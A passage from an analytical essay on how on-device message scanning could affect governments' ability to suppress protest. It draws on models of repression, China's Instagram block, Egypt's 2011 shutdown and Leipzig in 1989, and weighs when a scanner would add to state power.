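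The government can therefore become better at preventing protest without becoming safer. Suppose it stops 60% of opposition movements early, and the rest have a 20% chance of success. Its risk of falling is then 8%. If new technology lets it stop 80% of movements and the rest still have a 20% chance, the risk is 4%. But if phones also raise the remaining movements' chance of success to 50%, the risk is 10%.

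Dragu and Lupu also consider technologies that help only one side. They suggest that WhatsApp might make organising easier without giving the government anything new. In their model, the government still responds with more preventive repression, though it would prefer that the technology did not exist. Compulsory scanning of encrypted messages would be one such response. A technology that helps only the government leads it to repress more and its opponents to try less, so the government is less likely to fall. On this model, a political scanner that did nothing to help protesters would clearly strengthen the government.

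The AI model on a phone could also help protesters, for instance by translating leaflets without sending them to a company. The Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, recommends AI that runs on people's own computers as a private tool for activists. It lists Apple desktops, starting at $899, that can run smaller models. But such a model does not help much if a scanner on the same device can read everything the owner does with it.

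The model assumes that the government and the opposition respond sensibly to each other, but real governments quarrel internally and misjudge their opponents. As Dragu and Lupu (2022) point out in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, governments may also be slow to use a new tool, but can then put huge resources behind it. Protesters' early successes with encrypted apps are therefore weak evidence about what will happen once governments adapt.

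### How suppression can backfire

Blocking a service that people already use can lead them to learn how to evade censorship. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) examines China's blocking of Instagram in September 2014, during pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Millions of users on the mainland installed VPNs to get around the block. The VPNs also let them use Twitter and Facebook, and people who had shown no interest in politics began to follow activists and read censored Wikipedia pages.

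A scanner that suddenly stopped everyone from discussing a strike could have a similar effect. But a VPN would not get around a scanner on the phone, and replacing the phone's software is harder than downloading an app. The Instagram case is therefore good evidence that people will look for a way around the scanner, but weaker evidence that they will find one.

Egypt's government cut off the internet and mobile phone service in January 2011. The crowds grew, and President Mubarak resigned two weeks later. The protests were already growing before the shutdown, so the shutdown may not have made them larger, but it clearly failed to stop them.

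Censorship can also deprive a government of information it needs. King and colleagues suggest that Chinese leaders tolerated online criticism partly because they learned from it which policies and officials people hated. They cite the argument that regimes collapse when people stop bringing grievances to them. A scanner that reported private complaints might give rulers better information than they have ever had. One that only blocked messages would better protect people's privacy, but it would be riskier for the government in this respect, because rulers would learn nothing from it and could remain as confident as the Shah until a crowd appeared.

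Finally, people can organise protests without mobile phones, as they did in 1789, 1917 and 1979. In Leipzig in 1989, East Germans knew that people gathered every Monday after prayers at St Nicholas Church, so nobody had to send a message with the time and place. On 9 October about 70,000 came. Scanning cannot hide a meeting time that everyone already knows, although it could make it harder for a movement to agree on one in the first place.

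### When would a scanner add to a government's power?

A scanner is most useful to a government when four conditions hold together. First, most people use end-to-end encrypted apps, so the government cannot already read their messages on a server. Second, their phones are locked, so they cannot remove the scanner. Third, whoever controls the updates obeys the government, so a new target can reach every phone in days. Fourth, people have few other ways to reach a large audience, so a blocked message cannot easily spread elsewhere. These conditions are inferences from how scanners work and from research on protest.

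An established autocracy may gain less from on-device scanning than its wish to censor suggests. China has great influence over the phones sold there, but most of its people already use WeChat, which the government can already read, so a scanner would mainly add access to drafts, directly shared files and any remaining encrypted apps. An autocracy whose people rely on WhatsApp would gain much more, but it may have no influence over software updates that come from California. It might find it easier to ban WhatsApp and promote an app it can read, much as Russia now requires shops to pre-install Max.

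On-device scanning could be most useful to the government of a democracy that is losing its checks on power. Citizens there use encrypted apps on locked phones and trust the updates, and a scanner may already be installed because an earlier parliament wanted to protect children. A new government would not have to spend years building a secret police force with informers in every workplace. If it had packed the courts and could threaten Apple and Google with large fines, it could ask them a week before a disputed election to change what the scanner looks for.

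A government that ordered the scanner to block messages about a demonstration would still face obstacles. Engineers could leak the order, and researchers could find the new target on their own phones. While independent newspapers and opposition parties survived, they could announce the demonstration publicly, and blocking private messages would do little to hide it. Blocking would become more effective as those other channels closed. In the meantime, the scanner's reports could be more useful to the government than its blocks, because they would identify the people trying to keep the channels open.

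In a stable democracy, a government that blocked messages about a lawful strike would probably lose in court and then at the polls. Unions could also announce the strike on television. The more likely harm is that people who misunderstood or distrusted a child-safety scanner would avoid some lawful conversations. The studies after Snowden suggest that this effect could be real but small for most people. It could be larger for those with more reason to fear the police, such as migrants, and for journalists' sources, who might decide not to make contact.
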